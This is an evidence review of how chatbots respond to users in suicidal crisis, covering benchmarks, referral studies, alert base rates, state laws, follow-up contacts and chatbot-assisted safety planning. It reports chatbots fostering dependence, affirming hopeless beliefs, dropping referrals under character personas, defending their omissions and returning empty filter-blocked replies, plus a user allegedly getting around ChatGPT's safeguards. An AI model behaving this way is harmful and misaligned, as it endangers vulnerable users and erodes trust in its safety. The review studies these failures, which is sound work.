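*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages and, for each conversation, revised a list of things a good reply should do. A model's score is the weighted share of the list that its final reply satisfied. The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The clinicians' own sample replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the lists while revising their replies.

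| What the clinicians looked for | Median model | Best model in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizing the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Useful resources and safety steps | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models did better at avoiding mistakes than at taking action. Rein and colleagues examined the 36,337 scored conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis. In 12,824 of them (35.3%), the final reply left out at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians had asked for. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

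Models still offered some route to human help in most of this third of conversations. The researchers examined 200 of the 12,824 at random and found such a route in 94.5%. The advice was usually incomplete or too general, such as suggesting a therapist when the situation called for a crisis line. Only 5.5% offered no route at all (interval 3.1% to 9.6%), or about 2% of the conversations in which the model had recognized the crisis. In another 2.5% of the sample, the model offered a route that was inadequate to the risk.

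The scoring rule also counts some acceptable conversations as failures. Of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, 25 contained a route to help in an earlier reply but not in the final one. If a chatbot gives Nadia the 988 number, then asks whether Sami is awake, it may not need to repeat the number in its next message. Repetition may also do harm. In the survey, 81.2% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and the more often people received them, the more bad outcomes they reported.

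Three AI models judged the replies, but clinicians rating a sample of the conversations produced a gap of 38.0%, almost the same as the judges' 38.6%. Reply length is a bigger problem for the ranking. The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, more than twice as many as the typical model, and longer replies have more chances to satisfy items on the list. Adjusting for length dropped it from first place to seventh. The 35.3% result is less vulnerable to this problem, because the gap was nearly the same for short and long replies.

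A high DistressBench score may not mean a clinician would consider the reply good. When clinicians said whether they would send a reply, their answers were only weakly related to its score, and they often disagreed with one another. The lists also assumed American crisis services. DistressBench is good evidence that models omit steps clinicians asked for, but it can't show how many of those omissions would matter to a real person.

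The models often treated the omissions as correct. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of them their own reply beside one that met a criterion it had missed, and asked which was better. The models usually chose their own, even when they could identify the other as meeting the criterion. When the missing step was providing resources, 39.4% of their explanations justified leaving it out. These explanations may not reflect why a model wrote its original reply, but they suggest that training models to recognize crises more accurately would not, by itself, prevent the omissions.

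Sometimes a chatbot returns an empty reply, which gives a person in crisis even less than a scripted refusal with a phone number. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a safety filter had blocked it. This happened in 34.2% of attempts at conversations about escalating agitation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The rate fell to 1.7% in Fable 5.1. The researchers reached the models through a developer connection, so people using Anthropic's app may not have seen the empty replies.

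### When the number comes 885 words in

Benson and colleagues looked more closely at where models send people by giving eight models 840 short messages. The messages covered 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety, each at four levels of severity and in five wordings. All eight models made far more referrals once a message mentioned any symptom, but they did not always make more as the symptom became worse. Four of the models often gave helpline numbers, and the other four rarely did.

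Most of those messages were about problems such as insomnia or shakiness, for which a suicide helpline may not be appropriate. Only 15 of the 840 expressed suicidal thoughts. Every model made some kind of referral in nearly all its replies to these 15. GPT-5 Mini always gave a helpline and rarely suggested a mental health professional, while three open models suggested a professional more often than a helpline. A helpline can help Nadia at two in the morning, when a therapist with an opening next week is not much use, but it will not treat her depression over the next few months.

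Someone in distress may stop reading long before they reach a helpline number. On average, helplines appeared about two-thirds of the way through a reply, and when Google's Gemma 3 included one, an average of 885 words came before it. Nearly all the numbers were for services in the United States, England, Canada or Australia, although some models asked where the user lived.

Instructions to play a character had the largest effect on referrals. Benson and colleagues told the models to adopt personas copied from the descriptions of popular Character.AI characters. Most models then made fewer than half as many referrals as before, and referrals also fell for the most severe symptoms. A user talking to a companion chatbot might be acting out a story or might just as easily be saying something true. The test did not use Character.AI itself, so it can't show how often the company's own safeguards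 would have supplied a referral.

The study mostly tested small models, and it tested the two commercial ones in March 2026, so today's leading chatbots may do better. But any company can check the simple things the study identified, such as whether the number comes early in the reply, works in the user's country and still appears when the chatbot is playing a character.

### Do people in crisis want more than a number?

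Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who was thinking about suicide and partly wanted to act on it. The most popular reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

The researchers then scored how strongly each person preferred the three replies that gave resources or involved another human over the three that continued the conversation. Scores could range from −3 to +3, and a positive score meant the person preferred resources and human contact.

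| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more signs of high risk | +0.07 |

People at higher risk were less enthusiastic about crisis resources and human handoffs, but they did not reject them. Their score of +0.07 means that, on average, they ranked the two kinds of reply about equally. The question was also hypothetical. The replies people prefer may not keep them safe, and someone who wants to be left alone during a crisis may later be glad that another person came.

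Their reluctance can still make a referral less effective. About one in five participants (21.3%) used AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant's husband had Alzheimer's disease, and there was nobody to look after him if the participant went into the hospital. Repeating the helpline number would not solve that problem. A chatbot could ask what makes calling difficult and explain accurately what a counselor might do and that emergency services are sometimes involved.

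### Alerting someone else

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona she called Harry, in conversations that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her therapist, parents and best friend did not know she was suicidal. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to others.

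Rottenberg already had a therapist, but the chatbot had no way to tell that therapist anything. The case shows the limits of relying on a referral to pass on information, though one case cannot show whether a different response would have changed what happened. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to a trained human.

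ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, introduced more than a year later, could alert someone the user has chosen. Because the user consents beforehand, it somewhat resembles the fourth step of a safety plan. Nadia could choose Sami while she is calm, to avoid an unexpected alert to Leila, whom she fears burdening. But the feature can help only people who turn it on, and those who hide their suicidal thoughts from everyone may be the least likely to do so.

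Sending emergency services without consent is a much more serious step than giving a helpline number, and human counselors can often avoid it. In a study of 491 calls to the American lifeline from people at imminent risk, about three-quarters of callers cooperated in making themselves safe, and counselors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of cases. Counselors who worked more hours a week did this less often. Software that alerted the police as soon as it detected danger would skip the conversation in which most of those callers agreed to accept help.

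It would also send help to many people who did not need it. Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated, and a detector correctly flags 95% of them. Suppose it also correctly leaves 99% of everyone else alone. For a million users, the results would be:

| Users in one week | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express suicidal planning or intent | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
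| Do not | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alerts, or about 12.5%, would be correct. The rest would concern people who had not expressed suicidal planning or intent. With one false alarm per thousand users, as in the earlier example, more than half of the alerts would be correct. Because so few users are in this kind of crisis, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of the alerts far more than catching the last 5% of real cases.

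Even a correct alert would not mean that the person was about to attempt suicide, because the 0.15% covers only what people write.

Human review can remove many of the false alerts. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 1,280 correct alerts and 500 false ones would remain, so 72% would be correct. But the system would miss about 220 of the 1,500 people instead of 75. With ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, reviewers would have to read more than 10 million conversations a week. At two minutes each, that would take about 8,500 full-time reviewers. Limiting review to users who have chosen a trusted contact would reduce the work. The error rates used here are illustrative.

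The right threshold depends on what an alert does. If it only shows Nadia a banner with the 988 number, seven unnecessary banners for each useful one may be acceptable. Seven unnecessary messages to relatives would be harder to justify, and seven unnecessary police visits would be dangerous. A company can use a sensitive detector to offer help within the chat, and save escalation for cases where the evidence is much stronger and the user won't accept less intrusive help.

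### What California and New York require

Benson and colleagues note that recent policy in California and New York treats referral as a key safety measure. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must publish details of the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including by showing users a notice that refers them to a crisis service.

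Referral is only one part of the protocol that both laws require, and companies may do more. But neither law requires a warm handoff, an alert to a trusted person or help with a safety plan. A chatbot could satisfy the referral requirement by showing Nadia the 988 number without asking whether she was willing to use it. The laws are also written for companion chatbots, so they may not cover a general-purpose chatbot if she uses one instead.

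California requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation and, from July 2027, to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports must include the number of crisis referrals a company's chatbot issued, but they don't have to include how many users contacted the service or what happened to them afterward.

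## When does continued conversation help, and when does it harm?

Suppose the chatbot has given Nadia the 988 number and she keeps typing. The chatbot could do three different things next, and people tend to call all of them "continuing to talk."

The chatbot could keep talking with her until she reaches another person. If Sami doesn't answer, it would suggest texting 988 and continue the conversation until a counselor replies. It could also stop once she is calmer and check on her the next day. Or the conversation could go on without a planned end, that night and most nights afterward, until she talks to the chatbot instead of Leila, Sami and Dr. Osei.

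| Kind of continued conversation | When it ends | Closest clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staying until human help is reached | When someone else is with her or talking to her | Helpline calls and handoffs |
| Checking on her later | After a short message | Caring contacts and follow-up calls |
| Open-ended talk in place of other support | No planned end | Almost none |

### Staying until someone else is there

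First-aid guidelines tell helpers not to leave a suicidal person alone, and callers to helplines usually feel better by the end of a call. Both support having a chatbot keep talking with a suicidal user for a while, but both concern human helpers. No trial appears to have compared a chatbot that stays in the conversation with one that gives a helpline number and stops.

This kind of conversation can easily turn into the open-ended kind. Zane Shamblin's last conversation with ChatGPT went on for hours, and the promised human never came. A chatbot that stays with Nadia while they wait for help should therefore keep asking whether she has sent the text, whether anyone has answered and, if not, whom she will contact next. An hour of sympathetic talk without those questions may feel the same to her, but it does not help bring anyone to her.

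### Checking in afterward

Caring contacts are brief messages that express concern for someone after a suicidal crisis, without requiring them to reply or do anything (*Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt*). The psychiatrist Jerome Motto had the idea, and he and Alan Bostrom tested it by sending letters over five years to patients who had left a psychiatric hospital and then refused treatment or dropped out of it. Significantly fewer of those who received letters died by suicide, according to *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents*. In *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues call the approach one of the few shown to prevent suicide deaths.

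Later results have been less consistent. Jobes and Chalker describe a trial of caring text messages for suicidal American military personnel. Those who received the texts were less likely to have any suicidal thoughts over the following year, and they made fewer attempts. But the texts did not improve the trial's main outcomes, which were current suicidal thoughts and serious suicide risk incidents. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students* gives a similar summary of the research, with some data showing fewer self-reported attempts after a year and mixed evidence on deaths and hospital visits.

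In the large study of caring letters to veterans, everyone in the randomized groups was assigned to receive nine letters over a year, and chance decided only whether a clinician or another veteran signed them. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* reports suicide attempt rates of 7.6% with a clinician's signature and 7.4% with a peer's. The University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis* presents the study as showing no reduction in attempts, but any comparison with veterans who got no letters must come from outside the random assignment, which makes it weaker evidence.

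Broader reviews are more favorable, but they include much more than messages. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* pooled 23 trials and found 28% lower odds of another attempt (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Many of those trials tested short courses of therapy, and the review could not give a separate result for calls, letters and cards. Adjusting for unfavorable trials that might be missing moved the odds ratio to 0.84, which was no longer significant.

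Timing may matter too. In one trial that the review lists as partly successful, a phone call one month after discharge reduced further attempts, but a call at three months did not.

More active follow-up seems to do better. *Active contact and follow-up interventions to prevent repeat suicide attempts* reports that, across two trials with 984 patients, those who received it after emergency care had about half the risk of another attempt within six months (risk ratio 0.48, interval 0.31 to 0.76). In one trial, case managers kept in touch with patients for months and encouraged them to continue psychiatric treatment.

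A chatbot could send Nadia a kind message the next afternoon at almost no cost. We don't know whether it would help her, because the trials tested messages from people, and part of the effect may come from knowing that somebody remembered. The message would also probably invite a reply, and if Nadia said that things were worse, she would need a further response. In the Idaho trial that compares calls with messages, staff at a suicide prevention hotline write back to anyone who replies, according to the registration copied by Syfrah.

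Companies also benefit when users return to an app. A caring contact contains no request, so a message like "I've been thinking about you, come and talk" differs from one in an important way. "I hope today is easier. Did you get hold of Sami?" is closer, though it still includes a question.

### What 20,000 real conversations can show

Most evidence about chatbots comes from simulated users. Stamatis and colleagues instead examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, from September and December 2025. Ash's maker employed four of the six researchers and partly funded the research of a fifth. All the users had agreed to share their data for research.

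Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can recommend a crisis service, and independent software reads the user's messages and can display a banner with crisis resources. An AI judge flagged 800 conversations as involving suicide or self-harm, and the banner software had already detected 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed that 80 involved suicide or self-harm. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of these. Both safeguards failed in the remaining three, which all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

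The researchers report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. The 800 include 264 conversations in which the clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the banner software missed, the chatbot failed in 3.8%, which is still a good result.

Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had decided. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot gave crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failures affect at most about 0.5% of conversations, but 99% of the conversations in the sample contained no risk for the chatbot to miss. With only six cases, the data are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46% among people at risk.

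One of the real conversations is a good argument for continuity. A user had worked out a private code with Ash, in which shapes and colors stood for self-harm and for how close the user felt to acting. Later the user wrote only in the code. The banner software didn't detect the risk, but Ash decoded the messages and gave crisis resources. Someone who hadn't seen the earlier conversation would not have known what the messages meant.

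The audit measured whether users received crisis resources, not whether they got better. The evidence of benefit comes mostly from users' own accounts, such as that of a person whose urge to self-harm went away after talking with Ash. These accounts don't show how many people felt worse and left, but they are a reason to test continued conversation properly, especially since many people in the 202-user survey had turned to AI to avoid burdening anyone.

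### Harm across two stages of crisis

Liao and colleagues, who work at Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, published their test of companion and general-purpose chatbots in October 2026. They invented six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, and wrote two versions of each, one having suicidal thoughts without a plan and one planning suicide. An AI model played each person in 20-turn conversations with the public versions of the chatbots.

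Another AI model, GPT-5.4, then marked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behavior, including shaming the user, discouraging professional help and agreeing with a hopeless belief. A reply could receive several marks.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful marks | Average marks, suicidal thoughts | Average marks, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.9 |
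| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% | 14.8 | 19.7 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | Under 2 | Under 2 |

The companion apps and Grok did worse when the simulated user was planning suicide, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini did better. Liao and colleagues warn that the judge may react more strongly to explicit danger. That could account for some of the worse results, but it would not explain why GPT-5.5 and Gemini improved.

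Chatbots that recognized a crisis did not always reply safely. Grok fully recognized the risk in 85% of its conversations, and almost as many contained five or more harmful marks. The companion apps offered about seven instances of sympathetic listening per conversation with users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan. But they gave those users crisis resources or an urgent referral in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots.

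Even the safer chatbots sometimes encouraged users to rely on them. GPT-5.5 received roughly three harmful marks per conversation with users who had no plan, and about 2.5 of those were for displacing human connection. The scoring guide defines this as presenting the chatbot as better than other people or as the only one the user needs. This is the main danger of open-ended conversation, and it can occur in replies that are otherwise kind and careful.

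The exact percentages should be read with some caution. Six outside experts approved the definitions of harmful behavior, but the study does not report checking the judge's ratings of the conversations against human ratings. The judge also came from the same company as one of the chatbots it scored. Neither problem seems large enough to produce a gap between 10% and 92.5%, so the broad ranking is more reliable than small differences within it. The ranking applies to the versions available between May and July 2026.

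### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might give a helpline number when someone first mentioned suicide, but much later give an answer that broke its rules. This statement deserves considerable weight because OpenAI can examine real conversations that outside researchers cannot see, and it had little to gain from admitting the problem.

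There is less outside evidence on conversation length. Rein and colleagues published 20 long conversations alongside DistressBench, each with about 40 exchanges, and 18 contained at least one violation. In 15, the chatbot went along with the user during a crisis without intervening. It encouraged emotional dependence in ten and reinforced delusions in ten.

However, people trained to provoke failures held these 20 conversations, all with one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and half were about psychosis. Each label covers a whole conversation, so the labels do not show whether violations became more common toward the end.

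The extra chances to fail in a long conversation add up even if the safeguards never weaken. If each reply had a 1% chance of a serious fault, about 5% of five-reply conversations would contain one, but so would 33% of 40-reply conversations and 87% of 200-reply ones:

chance of at least one fault = 1 − 0.99^(number of replies)

By the same formula, a constant fault rate of just under 6% per reply would produce violations in 18 of 20 conversations with 40 replies. To show that safeguards weaken, researchers would have to compare the fault rate per reply early and late in the same conversations. Rein and colleagues tried a similar comparison on their main set of conversations but withdrew the result because clinicians could not agree on which individual replies were safe.

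Since its statement, OpenAI has begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models and has added more reminders to take breaks. In October 2025 it reported that GPT-5 behaved as intended more than 95% of the time in long conversations that it had chosen for their difficulty. That figure comes from OpenAI's own test, and a model that passes it may still fail in a conversation that continues for months.

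### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide over several months.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him crisis resources but also continued conversations in which it discouraged him from turning to his family and supplied dangerous information. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company did not step in.

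OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the suit. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that the complaint quoted his chats without important context. No court had decided which account was right at the time.

Both sides' central claims about the conversations could be true, because a count of referrals leaves out what the chatbot wrote before and after them. Liao and colleagues accounted for this in their simulated conversations by scoring a harmful reply as harmful even if the chatbot had also given a helpline number.

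If a user keeps ignoring a referral, the chatbot should also respond differently the tenth time, such as by asking what makes calling difficult. First-aid advice is to make sure that someone close to a suicidal teenager knows about the risk, but ChatGPT had no way to do this when Adam Raine was using it. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents if its systems detect that a teenager may be in acute distress.

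### When sympathy turns into agreement

People say more to someone who doesn't argue with them or seem shocked. A chatbot that replies "That sounds exhausting" makes it easier for a user to mention that she has been thinking about suicide, which the chatbot needs to know in order to help her.

But her message contains both a feeling and a belief. She is tired, and she thinks everyone would be better off without her. A reply that responds warmly to both can end up agreeing with the belief. Liao and colleagues make the same distinction in their scoring guide, which counts a reply as harmful if it affirms a hopeless belief as true, but not if it only acknowledges the user's distress. This and other items in the guide suggest some things to look for.

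| What to look for | Sympathy that helps | Sympathy that harms |
|---|---|---|
| What the reply agrees with | That she is exhausted | That her family would manage better without her |
| How it treats possible danger | Asks whether she is thinking about suicide | Treats what she says as ordinary sadness |
| How it treats other people | Asks whether Sami is awake | Suggests that it understands her better than they do |
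| How it treats preparations she mentions | As urgent | As sensible, brave or peaceful |

Some replies fall on both sides of the table. When the simulated 13-year-old said she wanted to disappear, Grok's reply gave her two crisis lines but also told her she was allowed to wish she could vanish. The judge marked this as validating a harmful belief. A clinician might reasonably disagree, since it is common advice to tell a distressed child that her feelings are allowed. Replika's reply to the simulated widow was much more clearly harmful. She said she was about to end her life, and Replika answered as though she were going to bed.

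A cold reply can also do harm. Character.AI's "Therapist" character mocked a man who said he was a burden to his family. The judge found that the character had recognized the risk in that conversation. Measuring how friendly a chatbot sounds would catch the mocking reply but miss Replika's reply.

Clinicians judge chatbot replies more consistently when they are asked more specific questions. Rein and colleagues tried to track safety reply by reply, but clinicians' agreement on whether individual replies were safe was barely above chance (0.03, where 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.64 when they checked final replies in the same conversations against specific criteria. A company reviewing Nadia's conversations would therefore learn more by asking "Did the chatbot agree that she is a burden?" than "Was this reply safe?"

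## Can a chatbot help someone write a safety plan?

Suppose Nadia texts 988 that night, feels calmer and returns to the chatbot the next afternoon. The chatbot could then help her write a safety plan for the next bad night. Research shows that software can help people write reasonably detailed plans without a clinician beside them, but not yet that those plans prevent suicide attempts. Very little of this research involves language models.

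### Plans written without a clinician

In the first ED-SAFE study, part of the research that made safety planning well known, emergency patients filled in their own safety plans on paper, according to *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* (Larkin, Tulu and colleagues, 2023). But staff also worked on the plans with them in follow-up calls, so the drop in suicide attempts can't be credited solely to what patients wrote.

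Apps now let people write a safety plan at home. Australia's Beyond Now guides more than 50,000 people a year through a plan, according to *Changes in self-determination among digital suicide safety plan users* (Rainbow, Tatnell and Melvin, 2026). An earlier study, *Digital safety plan effectiveness and use* (Rainbow, Tatnell and colleagues, 2024), followed 610 of the app's users for three months. Their suicidal thoughts eased, and they felt better able to cope with them. But the study had no comparison group, so many might have improved without the app.

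Users who wrote their plan with another person were more likely to include personal entries, but neither co-writing nor time spent in the app was significantly related to suicidal thoughts or coping. Someone may write a good plan in one sitting and rarely open it again, so a company that judged a planning tool by how long people used it would learn little about whether it helped them.

The conference abstract *MYPLAN* describes a randomized trial of Denmark's MYPLAN app, in which 365 patients received a safety plan either in the app or on paper. The researchers had hoped to enroll 546, and only 183 answered the 12-month questionnaire that measured the main outcome, suicidal thoughts. A trial with that many people can reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about 0.4 standard deviations. The abstract gives no outcome results because the researchers did not yet know which group was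 which. Both groups also received standard treatment, so the trial compares two formats and can't show whether people can plan well alone.

In its pilot trial, Jaspr Health's tablet app for emergency patients was linked to better care and less distress. Dimeff and colleagues (2021) called the app clinically effective but acknowledged that the trial had limited statistical power. When two sites later used the app in routine care, 88.8% of patients at one and 84% at the other recommended it (Dimeff and colleagues, 2024), though patients can recommend an app that doesn't reduce their suicide risk.

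A larger Jaspr trial should be more informative. Tundra Space's *Evaluation of Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Implementation of Jaspr Health's Digital Platform* lists 670 adults and a completion date of March 2028. Researchers will call participants five times over a year to ask about suicide-related outcomes and check the Massachusetts death registry, according to TrialX. With about 335 people in each group, the trial could detect a fall in attempts from 20% to about 12%. Because the app also teaches coping skills and assesses risk, a good result would not show how much the safety plan contributed.

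### A scripted chatbot against two kinds of clinician

Larkin and colleagues came closest to testing whether a chatbot can help someone write a safety plan. They randomly assigned 47 emergency patients to make a six-step plan with a chatbot on a tablet, with a clinician in the room, or with a clinician by video. The chatbot presented scripted cues and questions, and the patient typed the answers. A researcher then rated each plan without knowing how it had been made.

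| How the patient made the plan | Median time | Median quality (out of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted chatbot | 15 minutes | 30 |
| Clinician in the room | 38 minutes | 30 |
| Clinician by video | 42.5 minutes | 28 |

The chatbot took less than half as long and produced plans of about the same quality. Patients found all three methods similarly acceptable. The trial had only 15 or 16 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in quality. The research team also included the app's developers.

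The patients also had clinical support. Most were in the hospital on an involuntary hold, 85% had a mental health evaluation during the visit, and about 62% went on to a psychiatric ward. Larkin and colleagues had not yet reported whether anyone used the plan or felt less suicidal afterward. The trial is good evidence that patients can answer planning questions on a screen, but Nadia would be answering them at home, without staff nearby.

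Larkin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which self-guided digital programs for suicidal people had a small but significant benefit. Those programs are a broader category than safety plans.

### What language models have been tested on

A scripted chatbot gives everyone much the same questions. A language model could follow up on Nadia's vague answer, but only if it can tell a vague entry from a useful one. To test that ability, Donnelly and colleagues had GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and o3-mini grade the entries in their 266 clinic plans. They compared the models' grades with those of trained coders, using a score from 0 to 100 that balances different kinds of error.

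On the original four-level scale, the best scores were about 52 for warning signs, 61 for coping alone and 61 for making the environment safe. When the researchers merged two of the levels, the scores rose to 79, 81 and 77. Fewer levels make agreement easier, and for coping and the environment the best version merged "general" entries with "somewhat specific" ones. A helper needs to tell those two apart to ask Nadia a useful follow-up question.

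Coders had marked 116 entries about the environment as containing no response, but the model gave 20 of them (17%) some credit. A chatbot that made this mistake might move on without discussing means safety. The model also underrated half of the most specific coping entries, an error that would lead a chatbot to ask Nadia an unnecessary question. These models are old, and current ones may grade better, but the study did not link any of the grades to what happened to patients.

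Models can also help clinicians practice safety planning, where a model's mistake reaches a trained professional before it reaches a patient. In Nobile and colleagues (2026), *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, 20 nurses and nursing assistants in Montpellier spent about 20 minutes making a plan with a patient played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model then took the role of a psychologist and gave them feedback, which they rated 8.35 out of 10. Their willingness to care for an actively suicidal patient rose from 6.65 to 7.75. The study had no comparison group, and nobody measured whether the participants' real patients got better plans.

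At least one research team has built planning into a chatbot for people in crisis. *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* describes a procedure in which the chatbot calms the user, explores the cause of the crisis and works out a practical action plan. The chatbot then tries to obtain a "direct commitment" from the user, which looks a lot like a no-suicide contract.

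No study appears to have followed people who wrote a safety plan with a language model to find out whether they used the plan, had fewer suicidal thoughts or made fewer attempts. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, a systematic review by Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), calls for follow-up research on the short- and long-term effects of chatbots' replies.

### Helping Nadia write it, or writing it for her

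The chatbot asks Nadia who could take her mind off things at night, and she types "Ana from choir." It asks, "Would you call Ana at two in the morning?" Nadia says no, because Ana has a baby, but Sami works nights. When the chatbot asks what might stop her from calling him, she says she would have to explain why she was awake. It asks what else they could talk about, and she decides to text him about Saturday's match.

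In another version, Nadia types, "Can you make me a safety plan?" and a few seconds later the chatbot produces a finished one.

| Step | What Nadia worked out | What the chatbot wrote for her |
|---|---|---|
| Coping alone | Take Biscuit to the living room and brush him | Practice deep breathing or take a walk |
| Distraction | Text Sami about Saturday's match | Call a friend or visit a café |
| Asking for help | Leila, after I ask her on Sunday | Reach out to a trusted loved one |

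Nadia has not decided anything, even though every step in the right-hand column has an entry and none of the entries is wrong. If she uses the plan at two in the morning, she may find that the café is closed.

More detail would not necessarily fix this. A language model can easily replace "take a walk" with a named park and a favorite album, especially if it remembers earlier conversations. A specific entry in a clinic record usually means that someone asked the patient a question and got an answer, but in a plan the model wrote, it may only reflect the model's writing style. The quality scores that predicted fewer hospital stays among veterans would then be much less informative, so a company should not use them to show that its chatbot writes good plans.

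A blank space does not help someone who is too exhausted to think of anything. In *Automated Digital Safety Planning Interventions for Young Adults* (Meyerhoff, Popowski and colleagues, 2025), the young adults wanted an automated planning service to help them come up with coping ideas. The chatbot could offer Nadia three suggestions, ask whether she has tried any of them, and leave out the ones she has no use for.

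### The six steps, one at a time

Warning signs may be the easiest step for a chatbot, because Nadia has already typed one. It can show her the sentence "Everyone would be better off without me" and ask whether that thought usually comes before a bad night. But it has only what she writes to go on. Leila might have noticed that Nadia stops answering texts a day before the thought comes, and a chatbot that never suggests asking Leila would miss this more useful sign.

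In the step that lists ways to cope alone, the obvious risk is that the entries will be generic. Clinicians face this problem too, and 45% of the coping entries in Donnelly and colleagues' plans were scored "general". Patients using the scripted chatbot filled in this step at least as fully as those working with clinicians. The chatbot should also be careful about listing itself as a way to cope. "Open this app" is convenient, but it could lead the person straight back to hours of open-ended talk.

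When Nadia lists people and places that could distract her, the chatbot can ask when each person is awake and when each place is open. It can't detect that she is avoiding someone on the list unless it asks. A question such as "When did you last talk to him?" may reveal that she listed him only to fill a space.

Asking other people for help is harder. Meyerhoff and colleagues report that research on digital plans has found users are often unsure whether they want others involved in making or using them. Some tools let people write a message while they are calm and send it later. The chatbot could help Nadia write one now, such as "Could I call you at night if things get bad?" But it has only her account of the relationship, so it needs to ask how the person she would contact has reacted before and, as a clinician would, let her leave that part of the plan blank.

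Professional contacts go out of date. In a RAND study described in PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*, ChatGPT consistently gave an older hotline number instead of 988. A company can prevent this by having the chatbot take crisis numbers from a maintained directory instead of generating them from its training. Dr. Osei's evening hours are harder to check, so Nadia should confirm them herself. In the emergency department trial, plans made with clinicians tended to have more entries in this step than those made with the chatbot, although chance could explain the difference.

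Means safety requires the most care. The chatbot could ask, "Is there anything at home you'd feel safer without for a while?" If Nadia says yes, it can ask who could collect the item and when, without asking her to describe it. It should not rank dangers or discuss how anything might be used. If she asks about either, it should decline to answer, treat the question as a possible sign of danger and ask about her safety. A clinician would often want to know more, because the right arrangement depends on the item, but the chatbot can leave those details to a 988 counselor or Dr. Osei.

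A company's safety filter that blocks any mention of dangerous items could end the conversation just as Nadia agrees to have one removed. Developers would need to test this step with the filters on. Even if the step goes well, the chatbot cannot check whether Leila came on Saturday, so it should ask Nadia.

### Should anyone plan during a crisis?

The review *The Prevention of Suicide in Older Military Veterans* recommends that a mental health professional complete the safety plan live with the veteran, at a time when the veteran is not actively in crisis. By that standard, a chatbot should not fill the professional's role, and a conversation at two in the morning is often a bad time to write the plan because the person may be in crisis.

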